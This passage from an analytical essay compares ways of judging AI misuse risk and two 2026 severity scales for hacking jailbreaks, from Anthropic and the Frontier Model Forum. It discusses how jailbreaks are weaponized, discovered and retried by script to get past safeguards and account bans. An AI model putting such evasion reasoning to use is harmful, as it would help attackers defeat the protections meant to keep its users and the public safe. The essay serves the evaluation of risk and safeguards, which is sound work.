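Clymer and colleagues, Murray and colleagues, and Anterola and colleagues all try to estimate the whole product of attempts, success and harm. The argument for this is that every safety decision has downsides, and only an estimate of harm can be weighed against them. The calculation also exposes assumptions that the other views leave unstated. For example, someone who calls a model too dangerous because a red team broke it is assuming an attempt rate.

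The nearest equivalent in developers' safety frameworks comes from regulation. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to write an example framework for a hypothetical developer, with separate steps for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether to accept them. METR later added risk tiers and warned that it doesn't believe the document reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer could include an estimate of expected harm in a framework like this, but could also complete every step without using numbers.

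Critics object that the inputs are too uncertain to give a useful estimate. Suppose experts agree only that there will be 20 to 2,000 attempts a year, with a success rate of 5% to 50% and a harm rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Multiplying these gives anywhere from one harmful case in 100,000 years to one a year. (These ranges are invented, but ranges this wide are not unusual.) A developer could defend almost any conclusion by choosing values within them.

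The break-even method partly answers this objection, since it only requires judging whether the true value is above or below a limit. It doesn't help when the limit falls in the middle of the range, as a tolerance of 0.01 does here.

#### The uplift view

On the uplift view, a failure matters little if it gives the person nothing they couldn't have got anyway. Most developers' frameworks start from this view. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Naver and NVIDIA. Every policy METR studied for the first edition in 2024 relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger further tests or protections.

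Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives an example of such a threshold, the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer could test for it with a trial like that of Hong and colleagues. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same reasoning in a formal argument about hacking. It divides the claim that a model lacks capabilities that would pose unacceptable cyber risks into smaller claims about particular attacks, and uses test tasks that stand in for those attacks as evidence.

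The view's main strength is that it can end an inquiry early. If a model can't help an attacker, nobody has to predict what attackers will do or try to break the model's safeguards. The view also keeps engineers from spending months on failures that are merely embarrassing.

Once a model reaches a threshold, the frameworks apply the security view. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that developers then add safeguards if the system could enable serious harm without them. The Forum acknowledges that both the thresholds and the protections are hard to get right for cyber risks. The core components the paper lists do not include an estimate of how many people will attempt misuse.

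The main difficulty with the uplift view is choosing the baseline, which the Forum's 2025 report on thresholds calls an open question. Another is that a finding of "little uplift" is less reassuring when many people try. With a million attempts a year and a success rate of 50%, tolerating at most 0.01 cases a year would require a harm rate below 1 in 50 million. No trial with volunteers could come close to establishing a rate that low.

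Anthropic argued from uplift in the Fable 5 dispute but applies the idea only in part. It designs Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and to be more lenient about those that other models can. However, it blocks ransomware, malware and data theft whether or not another tool offers the same help, on the grounds that these benefit attackers much more than defenders. That seems sensible, because if developers only compared their models with rivals, each could justify giving harmful help by pointing to the others.

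The expected-harm view is the most complete of the three, and the other two work best as shortcuts. The security view is a good shortcut when the limit on attempts is so low that people are bound to exceed it. At a success rate of 50% and a harm rate of 1 in 100, for example, a tolerance of 0.01 expected harms a year allows only 2 attempts a year, so whether there will be 5 attempts or 50 doesn't affect the decision. The uplift view is a good shortcut when careful testing finds no gain and the baseline is not in dispute. In other cases, someone has to estimate the product of the three rates, even if only roughly.

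### Two severity ratings for jailbreaks

In 2026 developers began to turn these judgements into a score. They followed the example of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 so that vendors and customers can discuss them in the same terms. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale when it redeployed Fable 5, as Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Both cover only jailbreaks that help with hacking.

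#### How the scales work

Anthropic's scale has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools they already have. A top score of 4 means that the jailbreak produces expert-level work or speeds experts up significantly, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Breadth measures how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. Ease of weaponization measures how much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack, and discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

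Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that produces expert-quality attacks could therefore still score low on ease of weaponization if only someone very good at prompting could make it work.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it, for instance, if the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness or if the jailbreak has already exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

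The Forum's framework is similar, as Tom's Hardware describes it. Assessors score capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery from 0 to 3. Gain and scope make up a severity score, deployment and discovery make up a likelihood score, and the two add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain acts as a floor and a ceiling for the rest, so a jailbreak that offers nothing new can't get a high rating just because it is easy to use. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful, but that ordinary measures such as platform policies should deal with it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026.

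The two ends of its capability-gain scale have different baselines. A score of 0 means the jailbroken model offers no improvement on existing models or tools, while 3 means it performs about as well as it would with no safeguards. A jailbreak that removed every safeguard from a weak model could fit both descriptions. Presumably 0 takes precedence, but the final version should make this explicit.

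#### Matching the axes to the three rates

| Anthropic's axis | Forum's component | Nearest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Harm rate, as uplift over current tools |
| Breadth | Capability scope | Success rate across different requests, and so the chance of completing a whole project |
| Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment | Success rate for users without special skill |
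| Discoverability | Ease of discovery | A predictor of the attempt rate |

The match is closest for capability gain, although the scales measure the size of the gain and the harm rate measures how often a success provides one. An assessor could give a jailbreak the top score because of what an expert could do with it, even if only 1 user in 100,000 is an expert.

A technique that works on every step of an attack raises the success rate across the whole set of requests. It also raises the harm rate, because a person who gets all the steps answered is more likely to end up with something usable.

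#### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would be severe. If the model found it today, the jailbreak would be informational, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero. The model does the same thing in both cases, and Anthropic explains that the level changes "because the baseline moved".

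This is the right treatment of uplift, but it means a rating is only valid for the date it was made. A jailbreak rated high in November could become informational by spring just because a competitor has released a stronger model with weak safeguards. The Forum's baseline also changes over time, so an organisation that compared average ratings from 2026 and 2028 could mistake a rise in the baseline for an improvement in safeguards. To avoid this, assessors could record the tools they used for comparison next to each score.

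#### Adding scores instead of multiplying rates

Expected harm is a product, so adding up scores looks like a mistake. It needn't be. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(attempts × success rate × harm rate) = log(attempts) + log(success rate) + log(harm rate).

If every point on every axis multiplied the risk by the same factor, adding points would be the same as multiplying rates. Anthropic seems to intend something like this, since it describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit".

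Neither scale comes with evidence that the points are equal in this sense, and they probably are not. In an invented example, publishing a secret technique raises its use from 10 attempts a year to a million, a factor of 100,000, while the step from the lowest to the highest capability gain raises the harm rate by a factor of 100. If both steps earned three points, the sum would treat them as equal, although the first raises the risk a thousand times as much as the second. Developers could estimate the real factors by comparing how often people used techniques before and after publication.

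A score that adds its components can also stay well above zero when one of them is zero, whereas a product would fall to zero. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, scores a jailbreak as ten times a weighted sum of four shares: the vendors affected, the models affected, the subjects the technique can be adapted to, and the average fidelity of the output. In its worked example, these are 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models, 2 of 3 subjects and 80% fidelity, which gives a score of 6.95 out of 10. If fidelity were zero and the other shares stayed the same, the score would still be 4.55, so a jailbreak that produced nothing of value would look moderately serious.

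Anthropic and the Forum avoid the worst of this with their rules for capability gain. The Forum's ceiling is stronger because it also applies to jailbreaks with a small but nonzero gain. On Anthropic's draft scale, these jailbreaks can still score points for being broad, easy and public.

#### No count of attempts

Neither scale counts how often people use a jailbreak. Discoverability stands in for that count, but it measures only how easily people could get the technique, not how many want it. Two jailbreaks on the same public forum would get the same discoverability score even if one helped with ransomware, which many criminals want, and the other with attacks on a rare type of industrial controller.

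Software security has had this problem with CVSS. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone works no better than choosing at random. Security teams responded with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, teams that use it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores.

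A jailbreak version of EPSS would be hard to build today. EPSS draws on over 1,400 features and on reports from many security firms, while evidence of jailbreak use sits in the private logs of a few developers. But a developer that knows what a reported technique looks like can search its own recent traffic for it, and could publish the number of accounts involved alongside the severity rating. That number would be a minimum, because the search would miss reworded versions. Under Anthropic's draft, even a thorough search that found no use couldn't lower the severity level, because assessors can only raise it. This rule is cautious for a single report but works poorly for a queue, because overrating one jailbreak delays the repair of another.

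Both scales also leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak does much more damage when the model is an agent with access to a company's servers than when it is a chatbot that can only talk. According to Kumari, Microsoft says people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. Resilient Cyber expects that organisations will have to adjust for deployment themselves, and that most won't, as happened with CVSS.

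#### Reliability without an axis

Red teams measure the success rate most often, but neither scale has a separate axis for it. Anthropic's criteria, announced at the end of June and quoted by Resilient Cyber, include reliability under ease of weaponization. Scores range from low for a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries to high for one that works on the first or second try. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain if an expert has to pick out the answers that work.

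Needing many retries and needing skill are very different obstacles for an attacker. Suppose a jailbreak works on 2% of tries, but a simple script can repeat it. It needs 50 tries on average, which may take the attacker a few minutes and no skill. Under Anthropic's June wording, the retries lower its score. The Forum's ease of deployment score depends on how much human steering and expertise the attack requires, so the same jailbreak could get the full 3 there.

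Which score is more accurate depends on whether the developer bans accounts after a few refusals. A jailbreak that works on 2% of tries will rarely succeed before such a ban, but without that policy it is almost as good as one that always works. Reporting reliability separately, as successes per try on a named set of requests, would let each developer adjust for its own ban policy.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will face the same doubts as software vendors who grade their own flaws, and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. The newsletter's writer helped found OWASP's own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the concern is fair. Capability gain, which has the most influence on both ratings, depends on a comparison with other models, and Anthropic and the US government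 could not agree on that comparison in June.
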